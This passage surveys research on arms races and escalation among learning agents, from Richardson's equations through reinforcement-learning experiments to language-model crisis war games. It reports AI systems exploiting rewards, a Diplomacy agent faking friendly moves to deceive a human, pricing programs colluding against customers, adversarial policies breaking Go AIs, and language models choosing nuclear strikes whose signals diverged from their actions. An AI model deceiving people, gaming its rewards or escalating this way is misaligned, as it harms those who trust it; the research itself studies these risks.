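If the defender starts with P = 1, the dividing line is at a capability of about 0.39, so an attacker who starts at 0.3 is on the safe side and one who starts at 0.5 is not. In both cases capability and prevention rise together at first, so early observations would look much alike. From 0.5, however, capability passes 0.6 before prevention reaches 1.61, after which prevention erodes and the attacker's growth accelerates. Nagaraj and Lee stress that both sides in this model follow fixed rules and don't optimize anything. Nobody has yet estimated the model's numbers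 from real attacks.

These thresholds determine whether armaments grow, but a different kind determines whether anyone uses them. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) models a nuclear rivalry in which both arms races and disarmament can lead to either war or peace. Kugler and Zagare (1990) explain why in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*. Each side has one level of expected damage below which it still considers war an option, and a higher one above which it will not start a war. When both arsenals are small, neither side can deter the other, and each is under pressure to strike first. When one side is well ahead, peace depends on its restraint. When both can inflict unacceptable damage, deterrence is mutual, and further weapons only widen the margin of safety.

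A race that starts from small arsenals must therefore pass through a dangerous region to reach a safe one. Intriligator and Brito suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union entered the safe region around 1974. Disarmament leads back through the dangerous region, and an effective missile defense can too. On this account, a runaway arms race could end in a tense peace, while a race with a gain well below 1 could settle at a level where one side is tempted to attack.

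Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, argues that these results depend on questionable assumptions about when states would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like. Kugler and Zagare point to wars that the model predicts but that did not happen. The model has little besides luck to explain why the Soviet Union did not attack China while China was building its first nuclear weapons, even though the two were bitter rivals and China could not yet deter it.

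### Striking first out of fear

War can also start without any build-up, as the American economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, realizing this, has a reason to shoot first, which gives the burglar even more reason to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

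Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström formalized a similar fear in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their game, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Almost every type of player would be happiest if neither armed, but a few would arm whatever the other did. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is for everybody to arm.

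A numerical version that replaces new weapons with a first strike shows how restraint breaks down. Suppose that a strike lowers a government's payoff by an amount between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and that only the government itself knows the amount. The strike also adds 0.5 if the other side holds back. A government that holds back while the other strikes loses 12. If neither strikes, both get 0.

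The 5 percent of governments with a cost below 0.5 will strike regardless. The others would prefer mutual restraint, but a government that expects a strike with probability p does better to strike whenever its cost is below 12p + 0.5(1 − p). When p is 5 percent, this threshold is 1.075, so about 11 percent of governments would strike. If governments expect that, about 17 percent would strike. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to about 25 percent, then 34 percent, and by the ninth step all of them would strike.

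The feedback gain here is also above 1, but it acts through expectations instead of weapons. Each extra percentage point in the expected chance of attack makes another 1.15 percent of governments willing to strike. If the loss from being caught unprepared were 6 instead of 12, the figure would be 0.55, and the reasoning would stop with about 11 percent of governments striking. Anything that makes a surprise attack less devastating therefore damps this feedback. An observer who counts weapons would miss it in either case, because planners can go through the whole sequence of reasoning before anyone moves. Learning agents that do not reason this way could still reach the same outcome through experience, if each attack they suffered made them quicker to strike and others learned from that.

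Information can stop the unraveling. In the model of *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988), peaceful intentions on both sides guarantee peace only if both sides also have complete information. Baliga and Sjöström found that even unenforceable talk helps. If hostile types are rare enough, their game with communication has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Two automated systems that cannot signal to each other lack this remedy.

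The case for striking first also weakens when other parties may be watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies an agent that has located another but can never be sure it knows of everyone nearby. In one example, the other agent is certain to keep attacking. If no unseen party acts over two further rounds, the agent's expected survival, counting the first round, is 2.63 rounds if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to be the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party acting at 44.5 percent or less. Over two hundred rounds, the limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above these limits, striking may still be better, but the agent needs a further assumption about how the unseen parties would behave to conclude that.

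### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each reads the other's precautions as a threat and responds with more of its own. They are in a security dilemma, where steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. Researchers have since recreated this situation with language models. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness. A firm response stops that side, while concessions invite further demands. The First World War is the usual example of a spiral, and the appeasement of Hitler is the usual example of failed deterrence.

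In Richardson's equations, the difference is the sign of l, which measures how B reacts to A. Take a = b = g = h = 1 again, with k = 0.5, and suppose that A becomes firmer by raising k to 1:

| B's reaction to A | Armaments at k = 0.5 | Armaments at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Builds more (l = 0.5) | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 3 |
| Backs down (l = −0.5) | A 1.2, B 0.4 | A 1.33, B 0.33 |

The same policy sets off a costly build-up against the first opponent but works modestly well against the second. If B backs down while A still reacts to threats, kl is negative and the race cannot run away. A designer who assumes the wrong sign could build a system that provokes a frightened opponent or yields to an aggressive one.

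Kilgour and Zagare object that spiral theorists such as Jervis assume that conflict escalates more or less by itself. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judges a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to protect itself, so a rival's response does not settle whether arming was a mistake. Even committed enemies may share an interest in avoiding a spiral. *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* recounts how Cold War thinkers came to argue that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate even in military policy, where their conflict seemed sharpest.

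A defender can also be firm through prevention, which threatens no one, so a defensive opponent would have no reason to escalate in response. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, the attacker chooses how much to invest in its capability, and its best choice rises with the expected prize and falls with the cost and with the defender's prevention. With their numbers, one more unit of prevention cuts the attacker's investment by 63 percent. It cuts the expected damage by 86 percent, because the attacker is weaker and also finds less to exploit.

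### What learning does to k and l

In a learning system, k and l depend on the reward. Suppose A's developers want a fleet half as large again as B's but also care about running costs, and penalize their system by

m(x − 1.5y)²/2 + cx²/2,

where m is the weight on missing the target and c the weight on cost. For a given y, the penalty is smallest when x = 1.5my/(m + c). A system that tries different fleet sizes and keeps those that score best will drift toward this rule, even if nobody programmed it to respond to B at all.

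It sends 1.5m/(m + c) boats for each of B's, a ratio that corresponds to k/a. If cost has twice the weight of the target, the ratio is 0.5, as in the first worked case. If the target has four times the weight of cost, it is 1.2, as in the second. Two systems with the second reward would learn to escalate without limit, because both are rewarded for a lead that only one can have. If the target were to match B, the ratio would be m/(m + c), which is below 1 for any positive weights, so two such systems could not run away.

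Shared losses reduce escalation. Suppose collisions become more frequent as either fleet grows, and add qxy to A's losses. A's best response becomes (1.5m − q)y/(m + c). With m = 4 and c = 1, setting q to 2 lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, and if B's system learns the same ratio, the gain falls from 1.44 to 0.64. If q is above 6, the ratio is negative, and A's system would respond to growth in B's fleet by shrinking its own, unless its own was already at zero. But the system can learn this only if collisions happen often enough and the losses are counted in its reward.

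This learner also treats B's fleet as independent of its own actions, like the no-regret learners that end up with two heavy patrols. If B eventually adds 1.2 boats for each one A adds, A's target rises by 1.8 each time. A system that modelled B's response would predict that each boat it added would move it further from its target.

Another kind of foresight makes an arms race less likely to settle. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) models states that divide their spending between weapons and consumption to serve their long-run interests. If the states are short-sighted, the race settles, as in Richardson's stable case. If each state instead predicts the other's future strength from its current rate of building, the race may not settle.

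If each side in Richardson's equations reacts to the armaments its rival will have T time units from now if the present trend continues, each unit of B's rate of growth adds kT to A's. In the first worked case, with k = l = 0.5, the race still settles with each side's armaments at 2 as long as T is below 2. Once T is above 2, each side's growth provokes faster growth in the other, and the race runs away. A learning system that extrapolates its opponent's build-up is therefore not necessarily safer than one that reacts only to the opponent's current armaments. It matters more whether the system can foresee how its own moves will affect the opponent.

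### How well the models fit

Historical arms races give Richardson's equations mixed support. According to PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, a survey by the economist Ron Smith finds the model plausible as a description of hostile neighbors, with some evidence that it fits the military spending of India and Pakistan. For Greece and Turkey, another pair of rival neighbors, Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000) report in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* that intensive study had found little evidence of a Richardson-style race. They instead model the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending, and estimate how likely the pair is to move from one combination of choices to another.

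Feedback can exist even when the model fits poorly. *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* notes that the model treats each country as a single actor with a single kind of weapon, whereas real budgets pay for many kinds of weapons and for pensions. Annual figures also give only thirty observations for thirty years of rivalry, during which the coefficients have probably changed. A good fit can also mislead, since two neighbors' budgets may rise together because both economies are growing. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou attribute a stalemate in research on Greece and Turkey to the difficulty of capturing motives, which distinguish an arms race from two build-ups that happen to coincide.

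The oldest objection to Richardson's equations is that states are not machines. Richardson held that people are guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", but he meant his equations to describe what would happen if people did not stop to think. Governments sometimes do stop to think, and the coefficients change when they sign treaties, change leaders or tire of the expense.

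The objection is weaker for two automated systems that follow fixed rules, because these do behave mechanically until somebody intervenes. Their coefficients are also easier to find, because an engineer can measure them in simulation. If the systems learn, however, the measurements may soon be out of date.

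## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents learn how to respond to each other during training, whereas the coefficients in Richardson's model stay fixed unless somebody changes them. Researchers can therefore watch the agents' responses form. They have done this with simulated gatherers, hiders, drones, Go players and shopkeepers, usually by training the rivals against each other.

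### Aggression when apples are scarce

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a small grid world called Gathering, where two agents collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

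Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent from the game. After 40 million steps of training, they counted how often the agents fired. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

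Leibo and colleagues played peaceful policies from the rich worlds against aggressive ones from the poor worlds to find out what kind of conflict this was. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, which have the same structure as the game of light and heavy patrols. Two aggressive agents typically take turns knocking each other out, and each gathers alone while the other is out. This is good evidence that learners can face a stable outcome that is bad for both, even though nobody wrote it into the rewards. It is weaker evidence that a given pair had reached such an outcome, because the policies in the comparison came from different worlds.

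Larger neural networks also made the agents in Gathering more aggressive, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when the prey is caught. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So greater ability favored whichever behavior was harder to learn, and we can't conclude from these games that more capable agents fight more. Researchers still use games of this type, as in the test suite *SocialJax* (2025).

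### Six phases of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI put a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. The hiders had the first 40 percent of the game to prepare, while the seekers could not move and neither team scored. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps.

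At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there.

The contest continued past this point, where the researchers had expected it to end. After a total of 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building anything.

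*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes this sequence as an artificial arms race. As in an arms race, each side's advance forced the other to adapt, but it was the agents' range of tricks that grew. A seeker surfing on a box did no more damage than one on foot, and the points at stake never changed. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that the strategies available in this environment are "inherently bounded" and that a seventh phase is unlikely.

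*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, reports that the playground originally had no edge. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backward forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, so the distance they ran could grow without limit. The researchers then fenced the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. That made sense for a study of tool use, but it also limited the only quantity that had been growing freely.

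In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) studied a contest closer to the work of security teams. They trained one agent to break into a simulated network service by guessing passwords and another to defend it with traps and limits on the rate of attempts. Break-ins were much harder when the traps were effective and the defender had a good view of the traffic. Stable learning depended heavily on how the researchers shaped the rewards and scheduled the training. The game was zero-sum, so it could not leave both agents worse off.

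### Self-play that goes in circles

Hide-and-seek agents kept finding new ways to counter each other, but self-play can also produce endless change without progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces this to self-play's assumption that an agent that can beat its latest version can also beat all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without ever improving.

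The video game StarCraft II, in which players build economies and armies, has many such circular relationships. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained DeepMind's AlphaStar in a league of opponents. The main agents played against the whole league, including past versions, and played more games against opponents that beat them. "Main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. "League exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

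In smaller trials, agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong as agents trained with a mixture of self-play and past opponents, with ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. But the self-play agents lost more of their ability to beat earlier versions of themselves. Against the past version that gave them the most trouble, they won an average of 46 percent of games, compared with 71 percent for agents trained with the mixture. In the full league, recent players largely dominated older ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies. AlphaStar's online opponents did not know whom they were facing, so Vinyals and colleagues did not measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

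Later studies partly support this account. *TStarBot-X* (2020) found that training a StarCraft agent against its past versions let it keep surpassing them, but did not produce robust or novel strategies without specialized exploiters. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) reports that circular relationships in AlphaStar's league appeared as the exploiters joined, so the league's design created some of the circularity that later analysts saw. According to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023), relationships between the league's policies became less circular late in training.

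How much agents benefit from training against earlier versions of themselves also depends on the task and the amount of training. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents that trained against their current selves did slightly better at the card game than agents that trained against earlier versions, though longer training might have changed this result.

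*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with drones. One drone tries to keep another in view, and the other tries to escape. With equal amounts of training, plain self-play gave the best average results for both roles, but progress was far from steady. In one run, the pursuer kept a fixed evader in view 73 percent of the time after 10,000 updates but only 54 percent at the end. In a second run, its score fell from 71 to 43 percent. Against the evaders it was training with, the rate rose from 16 percent at the start to 91 percent in the first run and 79 percent in the second. A developer who tested the pursuer only against its current opponent would have missed its decline against the fixed one.

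Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that when agents learn together, training routinely shows oscillations and abrupt shifts in performance, even between runs with identical settings. So one calm training run is poor evidence that the next will be calm. But in the StarCraft and drone studies, the cycling was in which strategy beat which, and neither study found that the contests became more destructive.

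### Strong agents beaten by strange play

An agent that has trained against thousands of opponents may still fail against one that behaves oddly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied a game in which one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47 percent of games. The researchers then froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker lay on the floor in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of games. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games, so seeing the blocker had been disrupting it.

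Further training protected the runner from that blocker. The researchers then repeated the attack and found another blocker that beat the runner, this time by physically getting in its way.

Highly skilled agents can have the same weakness as the clumsy robots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The attackers were not good at Go, but they could trick KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo seems to evaluate a large ring of its stones as safe and then loses them.

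*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, and new attackers overcame all of them. One defense was a deliberate arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the improved KataGo. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games against it, even when the defender searched very deeply before each move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games against a defender that searched less deeply. Both attackers used variations on the ring trick that a human would find easy to handle.

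Defenses may be even harder to build when more than two agents are involved. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that PATROL, a retraining method designed for two-agent zero-sum games, does not apply to attacks involving several agents.

The Go contest did not settle in nine rounds, and it could not become more violent because a game of Go can only be won or lost. In a conflict like the one in the strait, strange play could make measurements of the feedback gain misleading. Engineers might find that A's system sends 0.9 boats for each boat it meets in ordinary patrols. An opponent that searched for odd maneuvers might find one to which the system responds with three boats, or with a shot if its designers allowed it to fire. An opponent rewarded whenever A's system makes a mistake could learn such a maneuver even if escalation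 isn't its goal.

### When a stable contest breaks up

In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) studied a game in which each player picks a position, for example on a political spectrum, and competes for an audience spread along it. Players receive a larger share of the audience near their own position. Whether the learners settle is determined by a single number, their reach σ, which measures how far their influence extends.

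If influence falls off along a bell curve, all the players can rest together at the audience's average position as long as

σ > σ_B √((N − 2)/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of players and σ_B is the spread of the audience. Players with a long reach lose little by staying in the middle. Once their reach is shorter than this threshold, a player who moves slightly away from the crowd gains more from the less contested audience than it loses at the center, and the others have reason to move too.

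For three players and an audience with two peaks, the threshold was about 0.19. Lovett and Fu ran the game from 10,000 random starting points at each of several values of σ:

| Reach (σ) | Where the three players ended up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | All at the center, in every run |
| 0.18 | At three separate positions, in every run |
| 0.125 | Chasing one another in cycles, in 97 percent of runs |
| 0.05 | Two near one peak and one near the other, in every run |

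These players followed the exact slope of their payoffs. Lovett and Fu then replaced them with reinforcement-learning agents that could not see their rivals' positions and had to learn from their own results. The same pattern appeared, although the center became unstable at a slightly shorter reach, about 0.17.

With two players the threshold is zero, so two identical players with this kind of influence always return to the center after a small disturbance. Cycles require at least three players, or players who differ. This fits the finding that chaos becomes more common as random games gain players, and it suggests that tests on pairs can miss instability that a third player would introduce. Past the threshold, players end up at new resting points or in bounded cycles rather than in runaway escalation, because the audience is fixed in size and one player's gain always comes out of the others'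 shares.

### Learning how the other side learns

The agents so far treated their opponents as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent instead considers how its own behavior will change what the other side learns. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

Let a and b be numbers that describe the policies of A and B, and let V_A and V_B be their long-run payoffs. An ordinary learner changes a in the direction that raises V_A while b stays fixed. LOLA assumes that B will take a learning step of its own, equal to η times the slope of V_B with respect to b. A's policy affects that slope. In simplified form, LOLA therefore changes a in the direction of

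∂V_A/∂a + η (∂V_A/∂b)(∂²V_B/∂a∂b).

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much A gains from a change in B's policy by how much A's policy influences the direction in which B learns. Suppose the two countries play the game of light and heavy patrols every day and can respond to the previous day's patrols. A gains if B sends light patrols, so the second term moves A toward policies that teach B to send them, for instance by rewarding a light patrol with a light one.

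Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers first saw independently trained agents defect continuously in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which corresponds to sending heavy patrols forever. The LOLA agents surprised them by learning tit-for-tat, a strategy nobody had programmed. A tit-for-tat player begins by cooperating and defects only after the other side has defected. Two such players who begin with light patrols each get 3 a day instead of 1.

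A successor, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), does not use an explicit model of how the opponent learns. Its agents produced another surprise by discovering extortion, a strategy that game theorists had identified only within the previous decade or so. An extorter makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but keeps most of the benefit.

In the patrol game, A could extort B by always answering heavy patrols with heavy ones, but answering light patrols with light ones only 60 percent of the time and with heavy ones otherwise. If B always sends heavy patrols, both countries soon get 1 a day. If B always sends light ones, it averages 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, while A averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.4. B therefore does better by giving in, which makes the conflict less intense, but it would get 3 under mutual restraint. A government that learned what was happening might well resist, but the model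 leaves out this possibility.

Agents can also use apparent restraint to deceive. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, on his experience against Meta's agent Diplodocus. They played a version of the game without conversation, and Diplodocus repeatedly made moves that supported his units and had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these moves as an offer of alliance and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack". If a learning agent responds to friendly signals with trust, its rivals can benefit from learning to fake them.

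### Sellers that learn not to undercut each other

The strongest evidence that rivals can learn restraint without any special method comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms whose pricing programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value. In the basic version, two firms chose from 15 prices each period and could see the previous period's prices. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

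The programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level instead of fighting a price war, even though a firm gains customers by undercutting its rival. Depending on the settings, their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the level under full competition to the level under monopoly.

The researchers then provoked a conflict by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, which made the deviation unprofitable. Over the next several periods, both gradually returned to high prices, at customers' expense. In the patrol model's terms, the feedback gain after this disturbance was below 1, and the programs had learned the damping themselves.

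Economists disagree about how significant these high prices are. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when the programs also learned from what they would have earned at prices they had not chosen. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices may result from too little exploration, because the programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the original algorithm in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which few real markets would allow.

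The disagreement matters for conflict as well as for prices. If the programs hold back because each has learned that the other will retaliate, their restraint can survive a provocation, as it did after the forced price cut. But a rival that experiments more widely could end that restraint if the programs simply never discovered the advantage of attacking. Each explanation may be right for different algorithms. Either way, the simulations are a counterexample to the idea that self-interested learners must escalate. Designers still cannot count on restraint, because a change in the learning rule can remove it.

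### What these agents could not do

None of these experiments showed runaway escalation, but few of them could have. An agent in Gathering can fire at most once per step, and its victim always returns to the game. Tang and colleagues limited their drones' thrust, penalized speeds above 6 meters per second and distances below 1.2 meters, and kept the drones inside an arena 6 meters across. The pricing programs could not go below the lowest of their 15 prices. These limits make experiments practical and, with real drones, safe, but they also restrict how far the agents can escalate.

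The experimenters also chose the agents' rewards. Dharna and colleagues describe an early reward in a StarCraft combat benchmark that gave agents points for damaging enemy units. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time. Because damage earned points, the agents learned to prolong the fight by repeatedly letting the shields recover and damaging them again instead of destroying the units. The enemies were not learning, so this wasn't a spiral between two learners, but two learning agents with this reward would both have had a reason to keep a battle going.

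A direct test would need two agents that each control an amount with a very high upper limit, keep learning while they interact, and are penalized for what they use. The researchers would vary how much each agent gains from being ahead. The patrol calculation predicts that the agents will escalate if this gain is much larger than the penalty. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction.

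## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers have let language-model agents choose among actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, a far wider range than the agents in Gathering or hide-and-seek had. Most of these agents are not trained as they interact, so the experiments show how agents with fixed but very complicated rules affect one another when each reacts to the history in its prompt. They show much less about what would happen if the rules changed during a conflict.

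### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations. In each simulation, one language model played all eight. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, disarmament, cyberattacks and a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarized the consequences, and its summary was added to the next day's prompts.

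Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and the researchers averaged the nations' daily totals. The average was higher at the end than at the start in all 15 combinations of model and starting scenario, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from about 10 to 26, in a scenario that began without any conflict.

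In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day. Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern behind these jumps. But the scoring makes them easy to produce, because a nuclear strike by one of the eight nations adds 7.5 to the average, more than Llama-2-Chat's typical score for a whole day.

Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, even though nations could disarm and gained political stability when they did. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic. But the action for building up forces added the same amount whatever other nations did, so a nation that chose it regularly while ignoring its neighbors would have produced the same steady rise. To establish a race, the researchers would have had to hold the forces of seven nations constant and see whether the eighth stopped building.

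GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and about 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, which suggests that the training developers give models before release makes a large difference. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward escalation because scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but they did not test this.

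In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move war game between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the players' decisions, even though the crisis was the same.

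### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a tournament that set newer models against each other in longer contests. In each game, two players drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

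On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current choice. They chose from 30 actions adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

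The models could adapt to each other because their prompts listed the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, and kept major betrayals for longer. They seem to have learned little from this record. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time in low-level exchanges, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time at levels between 200 and 500. Although this pattern was visible in their records, Payne found that Claude's opponents failed to adjust.

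An opponent's record could also mislead a model. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. An agent that extrapolates from past restraint can leave itself open to attack, much as Zijlstra did when he trusted Diplodocus's friendly moves.

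### Deadlines, accidents and threats

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a limit of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when time ran out won. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's play far more than that of the other two models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
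|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. An average of 78 is close to a full-scale conventional assault, while 200 lies between moving nuclear weapons forward and a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 reached level 450, limited nuclear use, in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without.

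Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The rules are a simpler explanation for at least some of the change. A nuclear strike on the last turn of a winner-take-all game has no later consequences, because the game ends before anyone can retaliate. In one such game, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and then used a nuclear weapon.

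The deadlines also came with particular stories, as Payne acknowledges, so their effect cannot be fully separated from the effect of the surrounding text. In one scenario, according to the prompt, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, the prompt ended with the words "all options must be considered".

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, the top of the ladder, without choosing it. Whenever a model in the simulation chose an action at a nuclear level, which began with nuclear signaling, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the action would accidentally rise by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out nuclear war. The jump from 725 was three rungs, the largest the rule allowed. Only Gemini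 chose all-out war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy strike.

In the terminology of *Dangerous Thresholds*, the last step in each of GPT-5.2's two games was accidental, but the earlier steps that made it possible were deliberate. An accident at a low level of escalation would have done far less damage.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Giving agents a way to explain accidents is evidently not enough if they don't use it.

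Threats usually did not make an opponent back down. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent lowered its escalation level on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Actual nuclear escalation, meaning level 450 or above, worked no better. Models chose it 28 times with at least one turn left to play, and their opponents de-escalated after four of those choices.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures clearly show that compliance was rare, but they are weaker evidence of provocation, because some of the opponents that escalated after a threat might have done so anyway. To find out whether threats made matters worse, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

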